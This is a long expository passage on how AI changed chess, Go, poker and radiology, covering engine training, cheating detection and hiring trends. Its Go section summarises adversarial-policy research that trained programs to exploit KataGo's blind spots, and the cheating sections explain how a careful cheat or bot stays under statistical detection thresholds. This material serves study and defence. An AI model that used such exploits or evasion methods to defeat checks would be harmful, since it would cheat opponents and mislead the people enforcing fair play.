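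Gaessler and Piezunka also found that the gains went mainly to players weaker than the best machine then on sale. Players in countries with few chess events benefited more, which fits the idea that machines replaced scarce human practice partners. The evidence from the games themselves was weaker. Early machines varied their openings little when playing White, so people usually played White against them. Access to machines improved players' moves more with White than with Black, but the difference was not statistically significant.

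Practice against a machine may not have prepared players well to exploit human blunders. In games between Western and Soviet players, access to chess computers raised the chance of winning by 7.7 percentage points when the opponent made no blunder, but by only 4.9 points when the opponent did. Gaessler and Piezunka's explanation is that machines, unlike people, do not blunder because they tire or lose concentration, so someone who trains mostly against machines gets less practice at noticing and punishing such mistakes.

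Simple arithmetic could produce much the same gap. Suppose an opponent's blunder turns a fixed share of the games a player would not otherwise have won into wins. Players with access already win more often, so they have fewer games that a blunder could turn into wins. For players without access, a blunder raised the chance of winning by 32.4 points, so the share must be at least 32.4%. Multiplying that by the 7.7-point advantage of players with access gives a gap of at least 2.5 points, and the observed gap was 2.8. The players may still have missed a lesson about human mistakes, but this result is weak evidence for it. Players today can also find human opponents online at any hour, which should make such a gap easier to close.

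### Elite players in the engine era

Since the gains went to players weaker than their machines, the best players should have benefited only later. Bilalić and colleagues examined 11.6 million moves from 1985 to 2021, half by leading players and half by their opponents. The leading players were each year's top 20 overall, top 20 under the age of 20 and top 20 over 65. They compared each move with the choice of a modern version of Stockfish, excluding the first ten moves of each game and those after move 60.

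The top 20 played more accurately over the period, and their accuracy had a correlation of 0.75 with the strength of the best available engine, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. Two series that both rise over time often correlate, so this is weak evidence that engines caused the improvement. The juniors improved suddenly around 1999, when powerful home computers and the internet were spreading. Engines arrived together with online games and large databases, and the study can't separate their effects.

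Some of the improvement may also come from memorized preparation rather than better thinking at the board, and these figures don't separate the two. Excluding the first ten moves removes only part of an opening that players may know for 20 moves, so a move recalled from an engine's analysis at move 15 would count as a good decision.

The neural-network engines of the late 2010s produced no visible gain among the top 20 players. Bilalić and colleagues suggest that older engines were already so far ahead of humans that a little more strength made no difference. Carlsen said that AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught program, had changed his style, and he began to sacrifice material more often for long-term activity. His accuracy in 2018 and 2019 was high, but not as high as in the early 2010s. Engines can apparently change a champion's style without improving their accuracy.

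### Memorised openings and Chess960

Heavy preparation can also spoil the contest. In the 2018 world championship match, Carlsen and Fabiano Caruana drew all 12 classical games in more than 50 hours of play, so rapid games decided the winner. Carlsen declined to defend the title after 2021, citing a lack of motivation. TechSpot reports that draws have become more common among top players and that some events look like demonstrations of preparation. But fears that draws would end classical chess now look exaggerated. Sindarov won six of his 14 games in the 2026 Candidates Tournament and lost none.

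One response has been to play faster. Short games leave less time to find the right move, so players make more mistakes and preparation counts for less. Defector reports that fast formats now take up much of the elite calendar, which suggests that organisers and audiences care more about an uncertain contest than about accurate chess.

Chess960 discourages memorisation by drawing the starting position at random. The pawns start on their usual squares, but the pieces behind them are shuffled so that the bishops stand on opposite colours and the king stands between the rooks. There are 4 × 4 = 16 ways to place the bishops, then 6 squares for the queen and 10 ways to place the two knights on the remaining 5 squares. The king and rooks fill the last three squares in the only permitted order, which gives 16 × 6 × 10 = 960 positions.

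Chess960 makes preparation matter less and judgment under pressure matter more, because players learn which of the 960 starting positions they will play only shortly before the game. A team that spent one day on each position would need more than two and a half years to cover them all, and its player would still have to remember the work. Carlsen has promoted the format as "freestyle chess", but it is unrelated to the earlier freestyle tournaments for humans and engines. Chess960 does nothing to stop cheating, since an engine can play all 960 positions far better than any human.

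### Enforcing the ban

Strong engines have given arbiters the job of keeping hidden devices out of the hall, in addition to supervising clocks and settling disputes. Arbiters can search bags and clothing, and organisers may use metal detectors or delay the broadcast so that an accomplice can't follow the game live. In 2019, officials in Strasbourg caught the grandmaster Igors Rausis using a phone in a toilet during a tournament. FIDE stripped him of his title and banned him for six years.

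Statistics can help decide whom to investigate. Regan, who compared freestyle teams with engines, also developed a method that predicts from a player's rating how often the player should choose an engine's preferred move, then measures how far the actual rate departs from the prediction. In a simplified example, a player is expected to match the engine on 55% of 250 independent moves. The standard deviation of the match rate is then √(0.55 × 0.45 / 250), or about 3.1 percentage points. A match rate of 65% would be 3.2 standard deviations above the prediction, which should happen by chance less than once in a thousand times.

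Such a result is still poor proof of cheating by itself, because among 100,000 tournament performances by honest players, about 70 would look at least that suspicious. A careful cheat would not stand out. Someone who used an engine for one move in each of nine games might change the result of several of them, but would match the engine's choices only about four more times than otherwise. That would raise the match rate by 1.6 percentage points, or half a standard deviation.

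Officials therefore need other evidence, and someone has to take responsibility for the decision. Carlsen withdrew from the Sinquefield Cup in 2022 after losing to Hans Niemann, whom he later accused of cheating. Niemann admitted to having cheated online when he was younger but denied doing so over the board, and FIDE's investigation found no evidence that he had. FIDE later fined Carlsen €10,000 for withdrawing without a valid reason.

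Online, an arbiter can't search the player or the room, so enforcement depends much more on software, cameras and the site's own staff. Most chess is now played on commercial platforms, and Averre describes FIDE as ill-equipped to regulate it. Turlov wants a single FIDE identity, with one rating, that players could use on every site. That would tie each account to an identifiable person, but it would not show whether that person was choosing the moves.

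## Professional Go after AlphaGo

Go professionals lost their lead over machines much more suddenly than chess players did. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, each trying to surround more territory than the other. Before AlphaGo, the best programs played at amateur level. In March 2016, Lee Sedol lost four of five games to AlphaGo. He and other experts had expected him to win all five, according to Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*

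Lee retired in 2019, aged 36, saying AI had become an opponent nobody could defeat. The Korean journalist 연 (2026) reports in *나도 AI로 직업을 잃은 사람...당황할 필요없다* that Lee is now a professor and describes himself as someone who lost his job to AI. But no tournament had replaced him with a program. Professional matches ban AI assistance, as chess tournaments do, and most of his colleagues kept playing.

### The profession ten years later

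Large companies sponsor the main tournaments, and top players still earn a good living from them. Wang Xinghao received 300 million won (roughly $200,000) for winning the LG Cup in June 2026 (Star News Korea, 2026). Shin Jin-seo, the leading Korean player, earned about $921,000 in prize money in 2020, according to Choi and colleagues. The July 2026 game records on Go4Go, an online database, include games from the 12th Korean Women's League and the second Japanese women's league. If the Japanese league is annual, it began about nine years after AlphaGo's victory. These examples don't show how lower-ranked professionals are doing.

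As in chess, the ban is harder to enforce online. In September 2020, a 13-year-old professional used a program in an online match against a leading player and confessed two months later. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2020) compared that match with her 51 others. Each of her first 50 moves lowered her winning probability by an average of 1.0 percentage points, compared with 2.4 in the other matches.

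The way professionals study has changed more than the way they compete. They used to learn from books and old games and review their own games in groups. Shin Jin-seo said in an interview quoted by Choi and colleagues that group review became "almost meaningless" once programs could show the winning probability after each move. Teachers have presumably also lost some of their authority over which move is best. But programs show numbers and sequences without explaining in words why a move works, so teachers can still provide that explanation. It is unclear whether this keeps as many of them in work, because research on Go has tracked players' moves rather than teachers' incomes.

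### How much professionals improved

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, examined 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021, all from the first 60 moves of their games. As the judge, they used KataGo, a free program much stronger than any human. In each position, KataGo chose its own move and estimated the player's probability of winning after that move and after the one actually played. The score for the professional's move, in percentage points, was

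quality = 100 − (win probability after KataGo's move − win probability after the human's move)

If KataGo's move led to a 55% chance of winning and the professional's to 52%, the professional's move scored 97. The quality of professionals' moves changed fairly little between 1950 and 2016, then rose sharply.

The researchers also measured each game's novelty. They found the first move that created a sequence not seen in any earlier game in the database, and subtracted its number from 60, so a new sequence at move 10 gave a score of 50. This index tends to fall over time, because each year adds more games that a new one might repeat, but it jumped after superhuman programs arrived in 2016 and 2017.

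New moves also improved more than other moves. Before these programs, a game's first novel move scored about 0.61 points lower than other moves, after allowing for the player and the move number. Afterwards, novel moves improved by 1.11 points and other moves by 0.60, which cut the difference to about 0.09. But each game has only one such move, so its extra 0.51 points add less than 0.01 points to the average over 60 moves. The novel moves themselves therefore explain almost none of the overall gain. They may be a sign of broader changes in how players think, and Shin and colleagues leave open whether novelty caused the better play.

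Players might simply have memorised the programs' moves. The researchers tested this in several ways:

- They removed the roughly 40% of moves that matched KataGo's choice. The remaining moves still improved after 2016.
- They looked at later moves. By move 21, 99% of games had left every earlier sequence, yet play also improved between moves 21 and 50.
- They examined replies made just after an opponent had departed from KataGo's preferred line. Those replies improved too.
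- They added 600,000 moves from games between AI programs to the database, dated just before the programs' arrival. The rise in novelty hardly changed, so players were not just repeating sequences of this kind.

These tests make it unlikely that players only memorised whole games, but they are weaker evidence against memorising sequences in one part of the board. Much opening play consists of separate fights in the four corners, so a position can be new as a whole and still contain a corner sequence that both players have memorised. A player might also have memorised another program's recommendation, which would count as a departure from KataGo's.

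### Watching AlphaGo and studying with a program

Professionals seem to have learned little from watching AlphaGo win. A 2020 study by Shin and colleagues covered 1.3 million moves by 357 Korean professionals between January 2014 and March 2020. Their play barely improved in the 19 months after AlphaGo's victory, but it improved markedly after October 2017, when the free program Leela Zero came out, followed by tools for analysing games with it. The gains came in the first 50 moves, with no visible change between moves 51 and 140.

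DeepMind had published AlphaGo's games but not the program, so players could see its moves but had to argue about the reasons for them. With Leela Zero, they could see several candidate moves, the winning probability after each, and the replies the program predicted. They could also try their own moves and see how the program would respond.

South Korean players doing compulsory military service served as a comparison group because they had little access to AI for at least six months. They did not improve significantly. After open-source programs arrived, players outside the army reduced their average loss per move by 0.28 percentage points more than those serving. Military service itself doesn't seem to explain the difference, since players who served in 2015, before AlphaGo, did not play significantly worse.

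This comparison is less informative about the period when only AlphaGo's games were available. The estimated benefit then was 0.08 points, with a standard error of 0.13, so the true effect could have been as large as the later one. The trend among all players is better evidence that the improvement came later. Shin and colleagues conclude that people learn from AI when they can see its reasoning. But the new tools also let players analyse their own games as often as they liked, and that practice may have mattered as much.

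### Who improved most

Choi and colleagues studied 749,190 moves by 1,241 professionals from several countries between 2015 and 2019. They date the change to February 2017, when an earlier program, Leela, received an update based on methods like AlphaGo's. Before then, professionals lost an average of 2.47 percentage points of winning probability per move in the first 30 moves. Afterwards they lost about 0.76 points less, a reduction of roughly 30%. The improvement was only about 0.2 points in the first full quarter and then grew by about 0.12 points a quarter, which fits the 2020 study's finding that most of the improvement came later.

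Players under 27 improved by 0.20 to 0.27 points more than older players. Their win rate against older players rose from 53.1% in 2015 and 2016 to 58.5% in 2017 through 2019. The study had no data on who used the programs, so it can't show whether younger players learned more from the same amount of study with AI or studied with AI more.

Weaker professionals gained slightly more than stronger ones. The reduction in average loss reached 49% among players in the lowest skill groups and 45% among the top tenth. Early chess computers had helped only players weaker than the machines, but the new Go programs were stronger than everyone, so even the best professionals could learn from them. According to 장 (2026) in *알파고 이후 AI 고도화… 쓸수록 새로운 '인간의 수' 나온다*, Lee calls the gap between himself and Shin Jin-seo the difference between heaven and earth.

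Younger players improved more than older ones mainly in the opening. Their extra improvement averaged 0.203 points per move over the first 30 moves and 0.050 over the first 180, which implies only about 0.02 points per move between moves 31 and 180. As in chess, players can prepare for the opening more than for any other part of the game, and the programs seem to have helped much less with judgment under pressure later on.

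### Copied openings and personal style

Professionals who study with the same programs may start to play alike. Most professionals once considered early corner invasions premature, but they became routine after AlphaGo, and a common complaint is that openings now all look the same.

Choi and colleagues' data give this complaint some support. After February 2017, professionals chose the program's first recommendation more often in the first 30 moves. The increase was 3.1 percentage points larger among younger players than among older ones. Since each player makes 15 of those moves, the difference amounts to about one extra match every two games. The age difference was smaller when any of the program's top five suggestions counted as a match, which suggests that younger players had learned its first choices in particular.

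Play could have become more uniform despite the rise in novelty, because many players can adopt the same new opening. Suppose that players in one year divide their games equally among five openings. The chance that two randomly chosen games share an opening is then 5 × 0.2² = 20%. The next year, 60% of games use a new opening that a program recommends, and the rest are split equally among four of the old ones. The chance rises to 0.6² + 4 × 0.1² = 40%.

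Shin and colleagues' novelty index counts a sequence as new only the first time someone plays it, so it rules out the most extreme kind of copying. But many games could still count as novel if players combined the same few corner sequences in different orders. A better test of personal style would be whether a program could still identify players from their moves as easily as before 2016. The claim that style has narrowed is plausible but poorly tested, and the researchers list changes in style among their open questions.

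Shin Jin-seo, whose nickname is a pun on the Korean word for artificial intelligence, played three games against KataGo in July 2026. Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026) says he received a two-stone head start and extra time because humans can no longer compete with the best programs on even terms. He lost the first game and won the other two. Afterwards he said he had played his own Go instead of imitating AI, according to 이데일리's *AI 흉내보다 내 바둑 뒀다* (2026).

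*AI 바둑神 꺾은 ‘인간승리’* (서울신문, 2026) credits his success to taking territory and avoiding fights. That plan makes sense for anyone who starts ahead, so it reveals little about style in even games. Still, a player famous for resembling a program could apparently play another way when needed.

### A losing strategy that beats KataGo

Four years before Shin Jin-seo's match, researchers had found a way to beat KataGo without a head start and without playing well. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program, called an adversary, in games against a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary could use KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, but it could not see the network's internal settings. It learned only from its own moves, which pushed it towards exploiting KataGo instead of imitating it.

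The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo running without search (that is, without looking ahead). It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the scoring rules favoured the adversary. The researchers blocked this trick with a hand-written rule and trained another adversary.

The second adversary found a deeper weakness. It gets KataGo to form a large ring of connected stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture, long after a human player would have seen the danger.

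Kellin Pelrine, a co-author and strong amateur player, learned the strategy from the adversary's games and used it without a computer's help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, enough for a professional to beat practically any opponent. Other people have since used the same kind of attack against several other leading programs.

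### Attempts to fix the weakness

KataGo's developers began adding positions from the attack to its training in December 2022. Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested later versions of this defence and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). For one, they put KataGo through nine rounds in which an attacker looked for a winning strategy and KataGo then trained against it. For the other, they built a new program around a vision transformer, a different kind of neural network, in case KataGo's network design caused the weakness.

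The table gives the results of ring attacks. The first three rows are from Wang and colleagues, and the rest are from Tseng and colleagues. In all but the first two rows, the researchers trained the attacker further against the defended program.

| Program under attack | Positions searched per move | Games the attacker won |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 10 million | 72% |
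| KataGo, May 2023, trained on attack positions | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023, same defence | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024, same defence | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| New program with a vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

Extra search helps but is not a practical fix. When KataGo searches 10 million positions per move, it can take over an hour to choose each move on a good home computer, and it still lost most of its games.

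The defences worked well against attacks the programs had already met. The original adversary won none of 50 games against the May 2023 version, even when KataGo searched only 32 positions per move. But Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, and it won 47% of games against the same version searching 4,096 positions. After the nine rounds, KataGo usually beat every earlier attacker. A new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the computing power used for KataGo, won 81% of games when KataGo searched 512 positions per move. It won only 4% when KataGo searched 4,096, so the defence had made attacks harder.

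Most of the new attacks were variations on the ring. People see them as the same trick and can stop them about equally easily, but the programs didn't reliably transfer what they had learned from one variation to the next. The transformer results suggest that the original network design was not the cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, in which a program trains only against itself and may rarely meet the positions that would expose its mistake.

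Another design looked better in a narrower test. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) combined transformer layers with a network like KataGo's. On positions from 24 games played by the original adversary, the estimated probability that the attack would succeed fell from 70% to 24%. They did not train a new attacker against their network, which is the test that earlier defences failed. KataGo has also changed since May 2024, so current versions may be harder to beat.

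### Stronger on average, weaker somewhere

A 97% win rate would normally mean the adversary was about 600 Elo points stronger than KataGo. But the adversary loses to amateurs, and KataGo beats professionals. No set of Elo ratings can fit all three results, because on a single scale, a player who beats a strong opponent should also beat a weak one.

In 2022, KataGo was far better than any human against the opponents it usually met. To be better against every opponent, it would also have to do well against strategies that no sensible player would try. By that standard, it was worse than a careful amateur, because it won at most 3% of games against its worst opponent, which many amateurs could beat.

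This lets humans usefully override KataGo in a narrow set of cases. Someone who knew about the ring could have watched KataGo play and stepped in before the capture, even if they were far too weak to improve its ordinary moves. They would have needed to know about the weakness beforehand, because KataGo's own confidence would not have revealed it, and neither had ordinary use. Professionals had used KataGo for practice and analysis since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness before. Strong players mostly study positions that arise from strong play, so they had little reason to explore this one.

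Finding such failures is a separate human role from playing well, and testers of other AI systems also perform it. In Go, a program did most of the searching, but people chose the target, blocked the first trick so the program would find another, worked out how the adversary won and checked whether its strategy worked elsewhere. Online players later found other versions of the ring, which KataGo's developers added to its training. People kept this role because they improved the result, but they could lose it if programs learn to find and explain such weaknesses on their own.

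## Poker after solvers and superhuman programs

KataGo could beat any professional and still lose to an opponent trained to find its weak spot. The designers of the leading poker programs tried to rule out such defeats by looking for a strategy no opponent can beat.

In Texas hold'em, the most popular form of poker, each player has two private cards and shares up to five face-up cards with everyone else. Players bet in up to four rounds. A player wins by showing the best hand or by betting until everyone else folds, so players can bluff by betting with a weak hand in the hope that opponents with better hands will fold.

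Predictable play costs poker players money because their cards are hidden, whereas a strong chess move is still strong when the opponent sees it coming. A poker player who bets only with strong hands gives them away, and sensible opponents fold. A poker strategy therefore has to set how often to bluff, call and fold with each kind of hand.

### Equilibrium play

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can do better by changing only their own. Brown and Sandholm's *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* gives the example of rock-paper-scissors, where the equilibrium is to choose each option at random a third of the time. This strategy breaks even on average against any opponent. But in poker, equilibrium play usually wins money, because the game is complicated enough that opponents make costly mistakes.

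This protection against losing holds in two-player games where one player's gain is the other's loss and the players take turns in each seat. It can fail with more players. Brown and Sandholm describe a game in which each player picks a spot on a ring and wants to be as far from the others as possible. Any even spacing is an equilibrium, but if each player picks a spot from a different even spacing, they can end up bunched together.

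Poker programs approach an equilibrium by playing against themselves, usually with counterfactual regret minimisation. The program starts by playing at random. After each simulated hand, it calculates how much more or less it would have won with each alternative action, and adds the difference to a running total for that action. It then chooses actions with higher totals more often. In a two-player game, its average strategy over all rounds converges to an equilibrium.

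### Libratus and Pluribus

Poker results depend so much on luck that even a long match can be inconclusive. In 2015, a program called Claudico lost to four professionals over 80,000 hands, by more than 9 big blinds per 100 hands. (The big blind is a forced bet at the start of each hand, and players use it as a unit to measure wins and losses.) According to *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021), that result was still on the edge of statistical significance.

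Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm of Carnegie Mellon University then built Libratus for two-player no-limit hold'em, in which players can bet all their chips at any time. In January 2017, it beat four leading specialists in that game. In an interview quoted in *AI Finds A Way* (2026), Brown recalled that people had not believed anyone could beat top players by such a margin. The professionals' search for weaknesses during the 20-day match also helped the program, because each night Libratus worked out better responses to some of the bet sizes they had used most.

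Pluribus, by the same researchers, played professionals at six-player tables in 2019. In one experiment a single copy played against five humans at a time, and in another five copies played against one human.

| | Libratus | Pluribus, one copy | Pluribus, five copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players at the table | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Professionals who took part | 4 | 13 | 2 |
| Hands | 120,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
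| Program's winnings per 100 hands, in big blinds | 14.7 | 4.8 | 3.2 |
| Chance of such a result if the program had no advantage | 0.02% | 2.8% | 1.4% |

The evidence for Pluribus is weaker than the evidence for Libratus. The 4.8 figure has a standard error of 2.5, so a 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.1 to 9.7, even after Brown and Sandholm applied a statistical method that removes much of the luck. Together, the two Pluribus experiments make it unlikely that the program won by luck, but the size of its advantage is uncertain.

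Brown and Sandholm also took Pluribus's steady results as a sign that the professionals had found no weakness to exploit. But they had only 10,000 hands in which to find one, and KataGo's weakness went unnoticed through years of ordinary use. Because Pluribus plays six-player poker, it also lacks the theoretical protection that equilibrium play gives in a two-player game.

### Why unbeatable play can earn less

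Suppose two players, a bettor and a caller, have reached the last round of betting with 100 chips in the pot. The bettor is equally likely to have a hand that is certain to win or a worthless one. The caller has a middling hand that beats only the worthless one. The bettor can bet 100 chips or check (not bet). If the bettor checks, the better hand wins the pot.

A caller facing a bet risks 100 to win 200. If a share *b* of the bets are bluffs, calling earns on average

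200*b* − 100(1 − *b*) = 300*b* − 100

The caller's expected profit is zero when *b*, the share of bets that are bluffs, is one third. A bluff risks 100 to win 100, so it breaks even when the caller calls half the time. These two frequencies form an equilibrium because neither player can gain by changing strategy alone.

If the bettor bluffs with every worthless hand, half of the bets are bluffs. A player who always calls then earns 300 × 0.5 − 100 = 50 per hand, while the equilibrium caller folds half the time and earns only 25. The table shows the caller's average earnings per hand, including hands in which the bettor checks.

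| What the bettor does with worthless hands | Share of bets that are bluffs | Caller calls half the time | Caller always calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always bluffs | 1/2 | 25 | 50 |
| Bluffs half the time | 1/3 | 25 | 25 |
| Never bluffs | 0 | 25 | 0 |

The equilibrium caller earns 25 whatever the bettor does. Always calling earns 50 against a reckless bluffer, but nothing if the bettor notices and stops bluffing. Poker players call this exploitative play, which means departing from equilibrium to take advantage of an opponent's habits. It also lets the opponent take advantage in return.

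*GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) calls the bettor's error a frequency mistake, because bluffing is reasonable here but the bettor does it too often. Equilibrium play does profit from a more basic error, such as calling with a hand that should always fold.

### Whether machines exploit opponents better than people do

Players need evidence of an opponent's habits to exploit them, and in poker that evidence accumulates slowly. An observer has to see the cards behind about 36 bets to distinguish, by two standard errors, someone who bluffs half the time from someone who bluffs a third of the time. If a suitable bet comes up once in 100 hands, that takes about 3,600 hands. Professionals can guess much sooner, based on their experience of similar players and how the opponent behaves at the table.

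In 2019, Brown and Sandholm judged that, except in small games, programs needed too much data to match people at adapting to opponents. Pluribus did not adapt to its opponents. GTO Wizard AI, which belongs to a company that sells poker study tools, does not either, though Provost and colleagues describe it as the strongest program for no-limit hold'em. *Beyond Game Theory Optimal* (2025) describes equilibrium-seeking programs as slow to exploit opponents who depart from equilibrium.

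Researchers have since built programs that do adapt. Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (*AlphaExploitem*, 2026) gave a program a record of its earlier hands against the same opponent and trained it against a range of flawed players. In Leduc hold'em, a simplified poker game with a six-card deck, it won about 1.1 big blinds per hand from weak opponents, roughly twice as much as a similar program trained without these additions. When the researchers hid the record, its winnings fell by half. It did equally well against weak opponents it had not trained against, so it seems to have learned to recognise types of player. But nearly all of the weak opponents followed fixed scripts and never reacted to its play, and Murgoci and colleagues say the method may be hard to extend to full Texas hold'em.

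General language models have also played full two-player hold'em with a record of past hands. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) ran 900,000 hands between ten models, in sessions of 100 hands, and revealed both players' cards after every hand. GPT-5.2 won 46.6 big blinds per 100 hands, far more than the 5 or so that Provost and colleagues give for strong professionals, but its opponents included some very weak players. The win rates don't show how much of its success came from adapting to its opponents and how much from sound play.

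Machines are clearly better than people at equilibrium play, but it is unclear whether they are better at exploiting opponents. None of these studies compared how much a program and professionals win from the same weak players. Such a test would be fairly simple, since both could play the same deals against the same people. Online, a program could draw on far more of an opponent's past hands than a person could remember.

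### Study, play and choice of opponents

Professionals now prepare with solvers, programs that compute near-equilibrium strategies. The player enters a situation, and the solver shows how often to take each action with each possible hand. Nobody can memorise all of these frequencies. For two-player hold'em with one particular stack size, *PokerSkill* (Li, Wang and Huang, 2026) lists 12 betting situations before any shared cards appear. With 169 types of starting hand, that stage alone involves up to 12 × 169 = 2,028 entries. For later rounds, players have to learn principles instead and apply them to positions they haven't studied.

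An experiment by Li and colleagues suggests how useful such principles are. Experienced players on the team wrote a library of advice, drawing on their own study with solvers, and a program gave a language model, GPT-5.5, the relevant parts at each decision. The advice clearly improved the model's play, though the model still lost to GTO Wizard AI, a specialised program that had no such help. Its losses fell from 13.2 to 5.7 big blinds per 100 hands.

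A poker player has to apply the principles during a hand as well as know them. Language models can explain poker theory fluently and still fail at this. Provost and colleagues found that GPT-5.3 reraised before the shared cards only with its very best hands, so an observant opponent would know from a reraise that it held one of them. People face a similar problem, with limited time and their own money at stake. Pluribus avoids it by working out what it would do with every hand it might hold before acting on the one it has. Humans can't do that at the table, so they rely on practice and self-control.

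Professionals also choose whom to play. Poker only moves money between players, and the operator usually takes a fee, so six equally good players will lose money on average. A professional's income has to come from weaker players, and finding a table of them may raise it more than another year of study. *Game Arena* gives an example with machine players. Grok 4 had a winning record against only three of its nine opponents, but it finished third in total winnings because it won so much in its favorable matchups.

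Solvers may make this choice more important. If everyone studies with them and makes fewer mistakes, the best players can win less money, whereas the prize in a chess tournament stays the same size when all the players improve.

### Bots and real-time assistance

In live poker, staff can keep machines out much as arbiters do in chess. The dealer sees the players throughout the hand, and floor staff can forbid phones at the table or remove someone who uses one. A player could still hide a device, but would have to use it in front of witnesses.

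Online operators see only an account's actions and whatever their software can detect on the player's computer. A bot can play the account by itself, or a person can consult a solver or similar program during a hand, which is called real-time assistance. Both break the sites' rules.

Strong programs are also cheap to run. Brown and Sandholm estimated that computing Pluribus's basic strategy would cost about $144 in rented computing time, and Pluribus played on two ordinary server processors. They withheld the code because people play poker for money. Li and colleagues published their program's code in 2026. Language models were still awkward to use as bots that spring. In a test by Provost and colleagues, GPT-5.3 took over five minutes per hand, at a cost of about 21 cents. Specialised programs are faster, and a bot doesn't have to be superhuman to profit from weak players.

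The largest recent scandal involved hacking rather than strategy software. In September 2026, a security researcher revealed that attackers had been seeing the private cards of high-stakes players online. *Malware in Jurojin and IntuitiveTables Updates Exposed High-Stakes Hole Cards* (Tupikova, 2026) reports that the attackers got in through table-management tools on the players' own computers. About 30 players are known to have been targeted (Sofen, 2026, *Third-Party Software Company Impacted By Online Poker Cyber Attack Issues Statement*). One of them, Ignacio Moron, estimated that he lost $100,000 to $200,000, including $60,000 in 15 minutes. *Superuser Scandal* (Richards, 2026) cites a report that one site had banned a suspicious account, confiscated $100,000 and refunded the cheated players.

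Equilibrium play does not protect against this, because it depends on the cards being hidden. In the earlier example, a caller who could see the bettor's cards would call every bluff and fold to every strong hand. Even against a bettor who bluffed at the equilibrium rate, the caller would earn 75 per hand instead of 25.

In October, the poker site GGPoker announced a ban on all third-party software from 1 December. The ban covers heads-up displays, which show statistics about opponents during play (Miller, *GGPoker's Dec. 1 third-party tool ban*, 2026). The site planned to scan for banned programs and to suspend or ban players who ignored its warnings (USPoker, *GGPoker sets Dec. 1 for ban on PokerTracker 4, Hand2Note*, 2026). Without these displays, players have to notice and remember opponents' habits themselves, so the rule also reserves part of exploitative play for humans.

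*GGPoker Bans All Third-Party Poker Software After Security Incident* (2026) reports that GGPoker also introduced checks for unusual win rates. These should work much better against someone who can see cards than against a careful bot. Provost and colleagues say the method for removing luck cuts the standard deviation of results to a third. Without it, Pluribus's standard error of 2.5 big blinds per 100 hands would have been about 7.5. On that basis, a cheat winning 100 big blinds per 100 hands would be two standard errors above zero after about 225 hands. A bot winning 5 per 100 would need about 90,000 hands to reach that point, and its win rate would then look like a strong professional's.

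Someone at the site therefore has to examine how the account plays and decide whether to close it and refund its opponents. Even if every operator published how many accounts it closed, those figures would be of little help in estimating how many bots went undetected.

### What professionals earn

There is little evidence on what professionals earn. The professionals who played Pluribus had each won more than $1 million, but Brown and Sandholm chose them for their success, and the figure doesn't show how long they took to win it or what they spent. Provost and colleagues' estimate of 5 big blinds per 100 hands is a round number without supporting data, and it applies to strong players, who may not be typical.

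Luck makes even accurate records hard to interpret. Brown and Sandholm couldn't establish any individual professional's win rate from their 10,000-hand experiment. At 30 hands an hour, a live player would need about 3,000 hours to play 90,000 hands, and the quality of their opponents could change in that time.

These figures don't show whether solvers have raised or lowered professionals' incomes, or how many people can still make a living from poker. Online operators could help answer both, because they hold complete results from before and after solvers came into use. They would have to allow for bots, whose winnings would otherwise be counted as professionals' earnings.

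## Why demand for radiologists grew

The evidence on jobs and pay is much better for radiology than for poker. Radiologists are doctors who interpret X-rays, CT and MRI scans and other medical images. In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton advised that people stop training them because it was "completely obvious" that AI would do the same tasks better within five years, or ten at most. The United States now has more radiologists than it did in 2016. *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Hinton clarified in 2025 that his prediction was only about image analysis. But whether to train radiologists depends on the whole role, not just that task.

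### Jobs, pay and training posts

The number of practising radiologists in the US rose 12%, from 34,328 in 2010 to 38,306 in 2022, according to a Yale study reported in AuntMinnie's *Radiologist pipeline trails increase in training positions*. The population grew too, so the number per 100,000 people rose only from 11.1 to 11.5. The Neiman Institute, a research body founded by the American College of Radiology, counted radiologists enrolled as providers in Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older Americans. Their number rose 17%, from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023, according to Imaging Technology News (2024). The Bureau of Labor Statistics gives a lower figure of 31,960 for May 2023, partly because its survey excludes the self-employed.

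Estimates of pay vary even more. Medscape, a medical website that surveys doctors, put average pay at $571,000 in 2025, up 9% in a year. The Bureau's average for May 2023 was $353,960, but that figure seems to include trainees, since the lowest-paid tenth earned less than $80,000. Mousa says in *AI isn't replacing radiologists* that average pay rose by more than 48% between 2015 and 2025. Consumer prices rose by about a third in that time, so the real increase was roughly 10%.

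Many practices struggle to hire. RadBoard, a recruiting platform, found 7,469 active job postings in May 2026, and about a fifth had been open for more than 60 days. AuntMinnie's *ACR/RBMA workforce survey* reports that 67% of radiologists surveyed said their practices were understaffed.

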